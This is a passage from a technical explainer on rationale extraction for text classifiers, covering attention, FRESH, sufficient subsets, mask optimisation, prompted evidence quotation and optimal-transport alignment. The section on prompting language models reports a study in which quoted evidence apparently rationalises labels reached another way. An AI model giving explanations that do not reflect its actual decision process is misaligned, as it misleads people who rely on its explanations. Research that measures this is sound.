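An engineer can therefore easily expose some faults by keeping the mask and replacing the selected words with words of opposite meaning. With the two-position code for film reviews, the predictions would not change, which would show that the words had no influence.

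The guarantee does not cover changes that alter the selection, so we cannot conclude from it that an unselected word was irrelevant. If the rationale is just "disappointed", a person who suspects that "Iran" determined the film's rating cannot tell from the rationale whether they are right. To find out, they would have to change "Iran" in the full text and rerun both parts of the model.

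## Extracting a rationale from a model that was not built to give one

Researchers get rationales from ordinary text classifiers and language models in four main ways.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every word | A trained classifier and, for some scores, its gradients or attention weights | A score for each word, cut to a chosen length |
| FRESH | A trained classifier's scores and labelled training texts | A rationale, and a new classifier that uses only the rationale |
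| Searching for a subset | Many runs of a trained classifier and, for mask optimisation, its gradients | Words that preserve the prediction |
| Prompting | A language model that follows instructions | A label and quotations from the text |

### Scoring every word and cutting the list

The simplest method gives every word an importance score and keeps the words with the highest scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists five families of scores: gradients, attention weights, Shapley values, simple models fitted to altered copies of the text (as in LIME), and perturbation, which deletes, masks or replaces a word and measures how the output changes. Integrated gradients, a common version of the gradient method, adds up the gradients at several points between a neutral input and the actual text.

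All of them reduce a word's role to one number, which can mislead when words interact. Suppose a classifier gives "not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive, "good" alone 0.9, "not" alone 0.4 and an empty text 0.5. LIME's simple model is usually a weighted sum with one weight per word. If all four copies count equally, the best fit gives "not" a weight of −0.45 and "good" only 0.05. But "good" has a large effect on this classifier, raising the probability by 0.4 when "not" is absent and lowering it by 0.3 when "not" is present. Its weight is small because these two effects nearly cancel in the average.

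The next step is to turn the scores into a rationale. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, compare two ways of doing so. One keeps the *k* highest-scoring words wherever they are, and the other keeps the unbroken span of *k* words with the highest total. Take the following made-up scores:

| a | slow | start | but | a | superb | ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
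| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

When *k* is 2, the first method returns "slow" and "superb", and the second returns "superb ending". If the scores measure only the size of a word's influence, as gradient scores often do, the first method's rationale for a positive prediction includes "slow", a word that counts against that prediction.

The scores don't determine *k*. Jain and colleagues set it to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, rounded to the nearest tenth of the text, and to 20% where there were no human rationales. A length set this way doesn't show how many words the classifier needed for a particular decision. The classifier might also make a different decision from the chosen words alone, because most scores measure a word's influence while the rest of the text is present.

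### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are convenient because the classifier already computes them. In the classifiers that the dispute is mainly about, a recurrent network turns each word into a vector, and an attention layer averages these vectors using weights that sum to one. The average determines the prediction, so a large weight can seem to show that the word caused the prediction.

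Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading in two ways. They first compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradients and by the effect of deleting each word, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For gradients, the average τ with a recurrent network was about 0.4 on film-review sentences, 0.37 on longer film reviews and 0.1 on posts about hockey or baseball. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was between 0.65 and 0.69 on the same three datasets. The lower agreement for the recurrent network makes sense because it mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, so a large weight at the position of "waste" is also partly a weight on the words around it.

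In their second test, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both. They conclude that highlighting "waste" as the word responsible is misleading.

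Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first test but reject the second. They argue that the network learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, and that replacing the weights by hand breaks that connection. An average film review in this data also has 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result. In their view, attention can provide an explanation even if other explanations exist.

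They also checked whether the networks needed attention by forcing all attention weights to be equal. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for detecting diabetes in hospital records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. The news dataset is therefore a poor test for either side, because attention weights cannot explain much about a classifier that does almost as well without them.

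In another experiment, they gave fixed weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. The "altered weights" in the table come from a complete network they trained to make nearly the same predictions as the original while attending to different words.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
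| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Altered weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights help on every dataset, so they are not arbitrary. The altered weights do much worse except on anaemia, where they work just as well. The experiment shows that the weights are useful for the task, but not that the original network relied on the highlighted words. The network that produced the weights had also read the whole text, so the weights themselves may carry information about the label, as a selector's mask can.

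The dispute did not end in agreement. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. Other researchers modified attention to make it a better explanation, for instance by making it sparse or accounting for the length of each word's vector. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several such attempts and cites Bastings and Filippova (2020), who ask why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when there are already methods designed to measure a word's importance. This is a good question for anyone who only wants a post-hoc rationale, since attention's only clear advantage there is that it needs no extra computation.

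### Training a new predictor on the extracted words

FRESH makes it unnecessary for the scores to be faithful. Jain and colleagues use them only to decide which words a new model will receive:

1. They train a classifier on full texts, which they call the support model, and use its gradients or attention weights to score the words.
2. They cut a rationale of fixed length from every text.
3. They train a new predictor on these rationales and the original labels.

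Each new text goes through the same scoring and cutting, and the predictor then classifies it from the rationale alone. The predictor does not influence which words are selected, so the two parts cannot learn a shared code, and training does not require sampling masks.

All the models compared use BERT or a close variant of it. The attention scores come from the second-to-last layer and measure how much BERT's classification token, at the start of the text, attends to each word. The table shows each method's F1 score, averaged over several random seeds, when the method keeps the highest-scoring words.

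| Method | Film-review sentences (20% of words) | News topics (20%) | Medical abstracts (10%) | Movie Reviews (30%) | MultiRC (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| HardKuma | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.50 | – | 0.44 |
| FRESH with gradients | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| FRESH with attention | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

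With the better of its two scores, FRESH beats both jointly trained models on four datasets and nearly equals the best one on news topics. It is also more reliable across seeds. On the film-review sentences, Lei and colleagues' model scored between 0.47 and 0.84, and FRESH with attention between 0.80 and 0.82. The best jointly trained run therefore beat every FRESH run, and FRESH's average is higher only because some jointly trained runs failed. On medical abstracts, FRESH's advantage is more than reliability, because even its worst run with attention (0.64) beat the best run of Lei and colleagues' model (0.53).

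The comparison has a weakness. The jointly trained models tended to select everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues adjusted these models' rationales to the required length at test time. The models' predictors therefore received shorter or longer inputs than they had trained on, while the FRESH predictor had trained on inputs of the required length.

A high score also doesn't prove that the selected words are well chosen. Jain and colleagues asked people to classify 100 film reviews from excerpts, and they were right 92% of the time with FRESH's unbroken spans. They were right 84% of the time with random spans of the same length, because almost any third of a film review reveals the reviewer's opinion. On MultiRC the figures were 69% and 65%.

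The rationale explains the new predictor's decision, not the decision of the support model that supplied the scores. On film-review sentences, the full-text model is right about 90% of the time and the FRESH predictor about 81%, if we treat the F1 scores as accuracies. With two classes, they would then disagree on between 9% and 29% of the sentences. Even where they agree, they may have different reasons. A bank that wants to know why its current classifier flagged a message would learn from FRESH only why a different classifier would flag it. If the bank can switch to the new classifier, this objection no longer applies, and the bank has to decide whether the explanations are worth the loss of accuracy.

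Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain why these words were selected. They also trained a separate network to reproduce the selections, which did not improve the results. Training that network on human highlights as well helped slightly on the medical abstracts but not on MultiRC.

### Searching for words that preserve the prediction

One can instead explain an existing classifier by finding a small set of words from which it makes the same decision. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call such a set a sufficient input subset. They write the classifier's output as *f* and the decision threshold as τ, so a review counts as positive if *f* is at least τ. A subset qualifies if *f* stays at or above τ when all the other words are masked, and if no smaller part of the subset meets that condition. To mask a word, they replace its vector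 with the average vector of the vocabulary.

Checking every subset would take too long, so the method masks words one at a time. In each round, it tries masking each remaining word, then masks the one whose loss hurts *f* least. Here is a made-up example with the sentence "Not bad, really quite funny" and τ set to 0.70.

| Words still visible | *f* | *f* if this word is masked next | Word masked |
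|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, really, quite, funny | 0.99 | not 0.48, bad 0.68, really 0.98, quite 0.97, funny 0.74 | really |
| not, bad, quite, funny | 0.98 | not 0.47, bad 0.67, quite 0.96, funny 0.73 | quite |
| not, bad, funny | 0.96 | not 0.45, bad 0.65, funny 0.71 | funny |
| not, bad | 0.71 | not 0.20, bad 0.40 | bad |
| not | 0.40 | not 0.50 | not |

The program then starts from the fully masked sentence and restores the words in reverse order until *f* reaches the threshold. "Not" alone gives 0.40, and "not bad" gives 0.71, so the first subset is "not bad".

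It permanently masks these two words and repeats the search on the rest. "Really quite funny" gives 0.78, and "funny" alone gives 0.75, so the second subset is "funny". The remaining words, "really" and "quite", give only 0.53, so the search ends. The output is a collection of separate reasons, each enough for a positive prediction.

Scoring words one by one would do badly here. Masking "not" in the full sentence causes the largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.48, so a one-word rationale would be "not", but the classifier leans towards negative when given that word alone.

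In the example, "funny" is enough by itself, but the program found the two-word subset first. Carter and colleagues prove that dropping any single word from a subset makes *f* fall below the threshold, and that masking the whole collection changes the decision. They do not guarantee that a subset is the smallest possible.

The first pass over *n* words takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 runs of the classifier. That is 15 runs for this sentence and 10,585 for a beer review of 145 words, although the classifier can process the inputs within a round together.

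They tested the method on a recurrent network that rates the aroma of beers, with τ at 0.85. The median rationale contained 3.9% of the review. For comparison, they ranked words by other scores and added them in that order until the network reached the same threshold. This took 5.1% of the text when they ranked words by masking each one separately, 7.2% with LIME and 7.7% with integrated gradients. In the worst case, integrated gradients needed 90% of the review, and the subset search needed 17%. When the other methods were limited to the length of the sufficient subset, they often missed the threshold. This confirms that individually important words do not necessarily work together as a set, though the comparison measures the property that the subset search optimises.

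The subsets can reveal differences between classifiers that are about equally accurate. Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which processes short groups of neighbouring words, to predict aroma. Words that were sufficient for one network were typically insufficient for the other. Some of the convolutional network's subsets were just "delicious" or "very nice", which suggests that it did not reliably distinguish praise for the aroma from praise for the beer in general.

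Carter and colleagues describe the method as entirely faithful to any type of model. The classifier makes the same decision on the masked text, but that text is nearly all average vectors and is out of distribution. They chose the average vector as the mask because it changed the predictions less than using a vector of zeros or deleting the word. However, they tested this by masking one random word at a time, while the search masks almost the entire review. The method also returns nothing when the classifier would make the same decision on a completely masked text, which may happen with the more common class.

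### Optimising a mask with gradients

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, search for a rationale by gradual adjustment. Their method, MaRC, leaves the classifier unchanged and gives every word a mask value between 0 and 1. Words with low values fade towards padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length. For each text, the program adjusts the mask to minimise

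−log *p*(*c* | kept text) + log *p*(*c* | removed text) + α₁ · (average mask value)² − α₂ · (average of log σ)

Here *c* is the class to explain. As in their self-training method, the classifier should recognise the class in the kept text but not in the removed text, and each word's mask value spreads to its neighbours over a width σ. The third term penalises long rationales, and the last favours large widths and therefore unbroken passages.

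The second term makes the result different from a single sufficient subset. With the made-up values for "Not bad, really quite funny", a mask that keeps only "not bad" gives 0.78 for the removed words, and the first two terms add up to 0.09. A mask that keeps "not", "bad" and "funny" gives 0.96 for the kept words and 0.53 for the rest, and the same two terms add up to −0.59. The rationale will therefore include both reasons unless the length penalty is large.

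An optimiser can also produce a mask that makes no sense, because the network behaves erratically on unnatural inputs. To make this less likely, Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise to the inputs and randomly set some mask values to 0 or 1 during the search. They compared MaRC with other post-hoc methods on a BERT classifier for the Movie Reviews dataset. In the table, occlusion means masking parts of the text in turn and measuring the effect.

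| Method | Token overlap with human highlights | Span overlap | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients (better version) | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | under 0.02 | 0.728 |

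MaRC has the best overlap with human highlights, and only Shapley sampling beats it on both other scores. Two versions of the plain gradient do much worse, with comprehensiveness scores of 0.25 and 0.29.

The preference for long passages makes the rationales look more like a person's but doesn't make them a better account of what the classifier needed. Without the term for σ, span overlap fell from 0.163 to 0.091, while comprehensiveness rose slightly, to 0.535. Dropping the term for the removed text lowered comprehensiveness to 0.304.

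The text results come from this one dataset because Brinner and Zarrieß found no other suitable one with highlighted passages. Each rationale needs hundreds of runs and gradient computations, which can take two to three minutes per text. That is acceptable for investigating a disputed decision but too slow for explaining thousands of decisions.

### Asking a language model to quote its evidence

The easiest way to extract a rationale from a language model that follows instructions is to prompt it for a label and the words in the text that support it. This takes only one run and no access to gradients. However, the model generates the quotation as it does any other text, so it can quote words that a person would cite whether or not those words affected its label.

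*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports an early comparison by Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), who found that importance scores, the older approach, were more faithful than explanations obtained by prompting and agreed better with human rationales. The better agreement with human rationales is surprising, since one might expect language models to imitate human highlights well even when those highlights do not reflect the models' own computation.

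In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied how the language of the explanation affects the words the model quotes. This language can differ from that of the input, as when a support team receives messages in Hindi but wants explanations in English. They translated test texts from e-SNLI, FEVER (checking a claim against a passage) and HateXplain (detecting hate speech) into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. They tested two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, which are far smaller than today's leading systems.

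The model is prompted to give a label, then copy evidence word for word from the input, and then write a short explanation. The two conditions differ only in whether the explanation should be in English or in the language of the input. The quotations are always in the input language, so the masking tests are the same for both.

Banerjee and colleagues use comprehensiveness and sufficiency to mean simpler measures than the ERASER scores. Their comprehensiveness is the share of texts whose label changes when the quoted words are masked. Their sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when only the quoted words remain. Higher is better for both. The table gives averages over the four languages, calculated from their results. In each cell, the first figure is for explanations in the input language and the second is for explanations in English.

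| Task and model | Label changes without the quoted words | Label stays with only the quoted words | Overlap with human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Qwen | 61.1% → 46.8% | 31.8% → 41.2% | 0.47 → 0.51 |
| e-SNLI, Llama | 63.5% → 56.0% | 29.4% → 36.3% | 0.33 → 0.47 |
| FEVER, Qwen | 62.5% → 25.3% | 31.1% → 53.4% | 0.22 → 0.23 |
| FEVER, Llama | 32.2% → 22.1% | 57.6% → 65.1% | 0.20 → 0.20 |
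| HateXplain, Qwen | 66.0% → 55.8% | 28.1% → 36.0% | 0.32 → 0.29 |
| HateXplain, Llama | 82.7% → 76.2% | 15.7% → 20.7% | 0.27 → 0.26 |

With English explanations, the quoted words are more often enough to support the label and less often necessary for it. The direction was the same in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and the drop in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19. The largest relative drop was for Qwen on FEVER in Hindi, from 57.9% to 10.1%. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the models handled the texts about equally well.

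In one Hindi example, the premise is that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. The hypothesis is that she used an umbrella because of the rain. When asked to explain in Hindi, Qwen quoted both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and masking them changed its label from entailment to neutral. When asked to explain in English, it quoted only the words about the rain, and masking them did not change the label.

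The language requested for an explanation can affect quotations that come before it, because the instruction is already in the prompt when the model starts to write. Banerjee and colleagues also asked for the explanation before the quotations, which made no significant difference. Rewording the prompt in five ways changed comprehensiveness by about 0.03 for Hindi e-SNLI, compared with a gap of 0.26 between the two explanation languages.

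They take the pattern as a sign of rationalisation after the fact, meaning that the model quotes words that seem to justify a label it reached in another way. A change in quotation length would not easily produce this pattern, because longer quotations should raise both measures. But if the English instruction made the labels less sensitive to any masking, comprehensiveness would fall and sufficiency would rise even if the quotations were equally good. Masking randomly chosen words under both instructions would help to distinguish this effect from rationalisation.

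It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the language mismatch. On FEVER, Qwen's comprehensiveness was only 27.1% when both the text and the explanation were in English, close to the 25.3% for foreign-language texts with English explanations. On e-SNLI the all-English figure was 65.7%, so the mismatch seems to matter more there.

The overlap scores are the weakest part of the evidence. For e-SNLI, the human evidence comes from translated written explanations, and a word counts only if it matches the input exactly. Overlap rose in most languages on e-SNLI and FEVER but fell in four of the eight combinations on HateXplain. In one Chinese example from HateXplain, Llama quoted an ethnic slur when asked to explain its label in Chinese. When asked to explain it in English, Llama left out the slur and quoted the general hostility around it, and masking that passage did not change the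 label. Banerjee and colleagues therefore recommend checking explanations in the language of the input and treating English ones as summaries for the reader, not as a record of how the model decided.

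## Aligning two texts with optimal transport

Given two texts, most of the methods so far would highlight each one separately, leaving the reader to guess which sentences correspond. With three highlighted sentences in each of two forum posts, there are nine possible pairs and six ways to match the sentences one to one.

Selecting from each text separately can also produce the wrong highlights, because what matters in one text depends on the other. For example, the forum writer who wants to delete duplicate files mentions a music collection and suggests comparing hashes. The music collection matters if the other post is about duplicate songs, whereas the remark about hashes matters if that post asks how to compute them for thousands of files. A selector that reads only the first post has to select the same words in both cases.

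Attention can link the spans of two texts, but ordinary attention gives every pair some weight. Sparsemax sets many weights to zero but can still leave hundreds of pairs between two news articles. Attention also distributes a total weight of one from each span over the other text, independently of the other spans, so a vague title that resembles everything can be paired with every span. Swanson and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which limits how much weight each span can receive as well as how much it gives.

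### The transport problem

Peyré and Cuturi explain optimal transport in *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) with the example of an operator who ships raw material from warehouses to factories. Each warehouse has a known stock, each factory has a known need, and each route has a price per unit. The operator looks for the cheapest shipping plan that empties the warehouses and supplies the factories.

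In text matching, the spans of the first text are the warehouses and the spans of the second are the factories. The problem has three ingredients:

- The cost matrix *C* has an entry *C*ᵢⱼ for each pair of spans, which is low when the two are similar. A neural encoder turns each span into a vector, and the cost is usually the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors.
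- The marginals *a* and *b* state how much mass each span sends or receives. Each list sums to one. With uniform weights, the *n* spans of the first text send 1/*n* each and the *m* spans of the second receive 1/*m* each.
- The transport plan *P* states how much mass moves between each pair. This plan is the alignment.

The best plan minimises the total cost

Σᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*P*ᵢⱼ

with every *P*ᵢⱼ at least zero, row sums equal to *a* and column sums equal to *b*. This is a linear program, because both the total cost and the constraints are linear in the entries of *P*.

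Monge's original eighteenth-century version of the problem requires each source to send all its mass to a single destination. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) points out that such a plan may not exist. For example, two spans with a mass of 1/2 each cannot supply three spans that need 1/3 each unless at least one of the two splits its mass. Kantorovich's 1942 version, which is the linear program above, allows splitting.

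Here is a made-up cost matrix for a text with two spans and a text with three:

| | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | *y*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| *x*₂ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The obvious pairs are *x*₁–*y*₁ and *x*₂–*y*₂. The span *y*₃ resembles neither *x*₁ nor *x*₂, as might be the case for a closing "thanks in advance". With uniform weights, the cheapest plan moves 1/3 from *x*₁ to *y*₁ and 1/3 from *x*₂ to *y*₂. Each *x* then has 1/6 left, which has to go to *y*₃. The total cost is

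0.1/3 + 0.2/3 + 0.9/6 + 0.8/6 = 0.383

The plan uses four of the six pairs, two of them only because *y*₃ must receive its share. Those two pairs account for about three quarters of the cost.

### Why the best plan uses few pairs

The plan that spreads the mass evenly, with 1/6 on each of the six pairs, has a cost of 0.55. We can add a small amount to *x*₁–*y*₁ and *x*₂–*y*₂ and subtract the same amount from *x*₁–*y*₂ and *x*₂–*y*₁ without changing any row or column sum. Each unit we shift changes the cost by 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.7 = −1. Shifting the full 1/6 empties two pairs and lowers the cost to 0.383, which gives the optimal plan from above.

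The shift was possible because the four pairs form a cycle, from *x*₁ to *y*₁, to *x*₂, to *y*₂ and back to *x*₁. Whenever the active pairs contain a cycle, we can move mass around it in either direction. If the plan is optimal, neither direction lowers the cost, so we can keep moving mass in one direction at no extra cost until some pair is empty, which breaks the cycle. There is therefore always an optimal plan without cycles. A network that connects *n* + *m* points without a cycle has at most *n* + *m* − 1 links, so this plan has at most that many active pairs. In the example, the limit is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

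The cycle-free plans are the extreme points, or corners, of the set of permitted plans. A corner is a plan that is not the average of two other permitted plans. A plan with a cycle is the average of the two plans we get by moving a little mass around the cycle in each direction, so it can't be a corner.

When both texts have *n* spans and all weights are 1/*n*, a corner matches each span with exactly one partner, and every active entry equals 1/*n*. This is Birkhoff's theorem of 1946, and the variants below depend on it. To see why it holds, recall that the links at a corner form no cycles. A network with links but no cycles must contain a point with only one link. Say this point is *x*₁ and its partner is *y*₂. All of *x*₁'s mass goes to *y*₂, which is exactly as much as *y*₂ can receive, so *y*₂ has no other partner. We can then set this pair aside and repeat the argument for the remaining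 spans.

For two news articles of 31 sentences each, the general limit of *n* + *m* − 1 allows 61 of the 961 possible sentence pairs. That is far fewer than attention uses, but Swanson and colleagues consider it too many to interpret.

### Solving the problem inside a neural network

Standard solvers for linear programs are slow on large problems. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, proposed adding a term that rewards spreading the mass, which makes the problem much faster to solve:

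minimise Σᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*P*ᵢⱼ − ε *H*(*P*), where *H*(*P*) = −Σᵢⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ(log *P*ᵢⱼ − 1)

*H*(*P*) is the entropy of the plan, which is larger when the mass is more evenly spread, and ε sets how much it counts. The solution always has the form

*P*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ · *K*ᵢⱼ · *v*ⱼ, with *K*ᵢⱼ = exp(−*C*ᵢⱼ/ε)

where *u* and *v* are lists of positive numbers, one for each span. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by alternating between two updates:

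*u*ᵢ ← *a*ᵢ / Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

*v*ⱼ ← *b*ⱼ / Σᵢ *K*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ

The first update rescales the rows to have the right sums. The second does the same for the columns, which moves the row sums off their targets again. In the example with ε at 0.1 and every *v*ⱼ starting at 1, the row sums after one round are 0.37 and 0.63 instead of 0.5 each. Further rounds bring them closer to 0.5. The updates use only multiplication, addition and division, so a program can compute gradients through them and train the encoder along with the rest of the model.

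The entropy term has the side effect that no entry in the solution is exactly zero, since each is a product of three positive numbers. Moving a tiny amount δ into an empty pair changes the cost in proportion to δ, while the entropy gain is about δ · log(1/δ), so the gain is larger when δ is small enough. The table shows the plan for the example at three settings of ε.

| Pair | Cost | Very large ε | ε = 0.1 | ε close to 0 |
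|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁–*y*₁ | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| *x*₁–*y*₂ | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.014 | almost 0 |
| *x*₁–*y*₃ | 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.153 | 0.167 |
| *x*₂–*y*₁ | 0.7 | 0.167 | 0.0004 | almost 0 |
| *x*₂–*y*₂ | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.320 | 0.333 |
| *x*₂–*y*₃ | 0.8 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.167 |

This is why Swanson and colleagues need a threshold, 0.01/(*n* × *m*), to decide which alignments count as active. In this example the threshold is 0.0017, so six pairs are active when ε is very large, five when it is 0.1 and four when it is close to zero. At ε = 0.01, the entry for *x*₁–*y*₂ has fallen to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

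Adding entropy makes an alignment less sparse, so it is an odd choice when sparsity is the goal. According to *Computational Optimal Transport*, the idea goes back to traffic researchers who wanted to get rid of sparsity, because real traffic spreads over more routes than the optimal plan does. Swanson and colleagues keep the effect small by using a final ε of 0.0001. At that value, even the lowest-cost pair in the example has a *K* of exp(−1000), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, so they start with a larger ε and lower it in stages.

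Even a small ε doesn't guarantee a sparse plan when several plans tie for the lowest cost. *Computational Optimal Transport* shows that as ε shrinks, the solution approaches the optimal plan with the highest entropy. If two texts have two spans each and all four costs are equal, every pair keeps a mass of 1/4 at any ε, although a one-to-one plan would have the same cost. Such ties could occur when a post contains the same sentence twice. Swanson and colleagues prove that adding a little random noise to each cost solves the problem. When both texts have the same number of spans, the best plan is then unique and one-to-one with probability one, and its cost exceeds the true optimum by at most the size of the largest possible noise. In practice, they did not need the noise, because the algorithm almost always returned a one-to-one plan without it.

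The repeated updates make transport slower than attention. On the forum data, one pass through the training set took 600 seconds with transport and 180 with attention. Aligning one pair of documents took 8.0 milliseconds with transport and 4.9 with attention.

### Copies and dummy points

To get fewer pairs than plain transport gives, Swanson and colleagues add extra points to both sides until each has *N* points, and give every point a mass of 1/*N*. Birkhoff's theorem then guarantees an optimal plan in which every point has exactly one partner. The extra points are either replicas or dummy points. Replicas are exact copies of a span, so a span with three copies in total can have up to three partners. Dummy points have zero cost with every other point and absorb mass that would otherwise have to go to an unsuitable partner. The method ignores pairs that include a dummy point.

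The number of remaining pairs depends on the number of added points. The table assumes that the first text is shorter than the second or the same length.

| Variant | Replicas of each *x* | Dummies added to *X* | Dummies added to *Y* | Active pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transport | 1 | 0 | 0 | At most *n* + *m* − 1 |
| One-to-*k* | *k* | *m* − *kn* | 0 | Exactly *kn* |
| Relaxed one-to-*k* | *k* | *m* | *kn* | At most *kn* |
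| Exact-*k* | 1 | *m* − *k* | *n* − *k* | Exactly *k* |

In a **one-to-*k*** alignment, every span in the shorter text gets exactly *k* partners. In the example, *k* can only be 1, because two spans with two partners each would need four spans on the other side, and there are only three. Adding one dummy point to *x*₁ and *x*₂ makes three points on each side. The optimal plan then pairs *x*₁ with *y*₁, *x*₂ with *y*₂, and the dummy with *y*₃. This removes the two pairs that plain transport needed only to supply *y*₃.

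An **exact-*k*** alignment has exactly *k* pairs, and no span appears in more than one of them. For exact-1, the program adds two dummies to *X* and one to *Y*, which gives four points on each side. If *x*₂, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are paired with dummies, at no cost, only *x*₁–*y*₁ remains. This works only if every real pair has a positive cost. Otherwise the program might pair two dummies with each other and keep additional real pairs.

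In the **relaxed one-to-*k*** alignment, there are enough dummies for every span to stay unpaired. If all costs were positive, every span would be matched to a dummy and the alignment would be empty, so some costs must be negative. Subtracting 0.15 from each cost in the example gives −0.05 for *x*₁–*y*₁ and 0.05 for *x*₂–*y*₂. Only *x*₁–*y*₁ now has a lower cost than a dummy, so it is the only pair left.

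The amount subtracted determines how similar two spans have to be to be aligned. Swanson and colleagues use the negative cosine as the cost in this variant, which is the same as subtracting 1 from the cosine distance, so any two vectors less than 90 degrees apart have a negative cost. If an encoder gives most spans roughly similar vectors, this threshold excludes almost no pairs. The results below suggest that this happened.

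Exact-*k* gives the most direct control over length, but increasing *k* can remove pairs from the alignment as well as add them. Suppose *x*₁ has costs of 0.1 with *y*₁ and 0.2 with *y*₂, while *x*₂ has costs of 0.15 with *y*₁ and 0.9 with *y*₂. Exact-1 selects *x*₁–*y*₁. Exact-2 has to use both spans on each side, so it selects *x*₁–*y*₂ and *x*₂–*y*₁, which have a total cost of 0.35, instead of *x*₁–*y*₁ and *x*₂–*y*₂, which have a total cost of 1.0. The exact-1 pair is missing from the exact-2 alignment, so we can't read the exact-1 alignment as the most important part of a longer one.

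The number *k* is also the same for every pair of texts. Two unrelated articles get as many aligned pairs as two reports of the same event, and only the costs show that the alignments are poor. Guerreiro and Martins later limited the number of aligned pairs directly in their selection layer, without dummy points.

### From the alignment to a decision

In ranking tasks, where the model has to find documents similar to a given one, Swanson and colleagues use the total transport cost of the alignment as the score. A lower cost means a better match.

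The training loss for ranking compares one similar document with several dissimilar ones and penalizes the model unless the similar one's cost is lower by at least a margin Δ. Only the dissimilar document with the lowest cost affects the loss. For example, with a margin of 0.2, a cost of 0.15 for the similar document and costs of 0.30 and 0.50 for two dissimilar ones, the loss is 0.15 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.05. When ε is small, changing one pair's cost changes the total cost in proportion to that pair's entry in the plan. Training therefore moves aligned sentences closer together in similar documents and further apart in dissimilar ones, and has almost no direct effect on unaligned sentences.

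In classification tasks, the alignment serves as a mask. The model averages the vectors of the aligned spans and passes the result to a small two-layer network, which predicts the label. The loss is cross-entropy.

At an ε of 0.0001, this second use has a weakness similar to that of Gumbel-softmax at a low temperature. With two spans on each side, the lower-cost of the two one-to-one alignments gets a share of 1/(1 + exp(−*d*/2ε)) of the mass, where *d* is the difference between the two alignments' summed pair costs. Even if *d* is only 0.01, the exponential term is exp(−50), and the lower-cost alignment gets practically all the mass. A small change in the costs then has practically no effect on the alignment, so hardly any gradient passes through it. Training can still change the selection by changing the vectors from which the costs are computed, but the classification loss provides little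 direct signal about which pairs to choose.

### Finding similar documents

The first ranking dataset combines posts from AskUbuntu and SuperUser, two technical forums on StackExchange. It has 730,818 posts with an average of 3.7 sentences each. The second, MultiNews, has 10,130 news articles with an average of 31 sentences each. Two articles count as similar if they belong to the same human-written summary. In both datasets, the spans are sentences.

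The table shows the average number of active pairs and precision at 1 (P@1), the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked document is similar. For exact-*k*, *k* is 2 on StackExchange and 6 on MultiNews. As in Gumbel-softmax, a lower temperature *T* concentrates the attention weights on fewer pairs.

| Method | StackExchange: pairs | StackExchange: P@1 | MultiNews: pairs | MultiNews: P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
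| Plain transport | 8 | 86.1 | 48 | 97.2 |
| One-to-one | 4 | 83.9 | 19 | 96.8 |
| Relaxed one-to-one | 3 | 81.8 | 19 | 94.1 |
| Exact-*k* | 2 | 87.8 | 6 | 96.6 |
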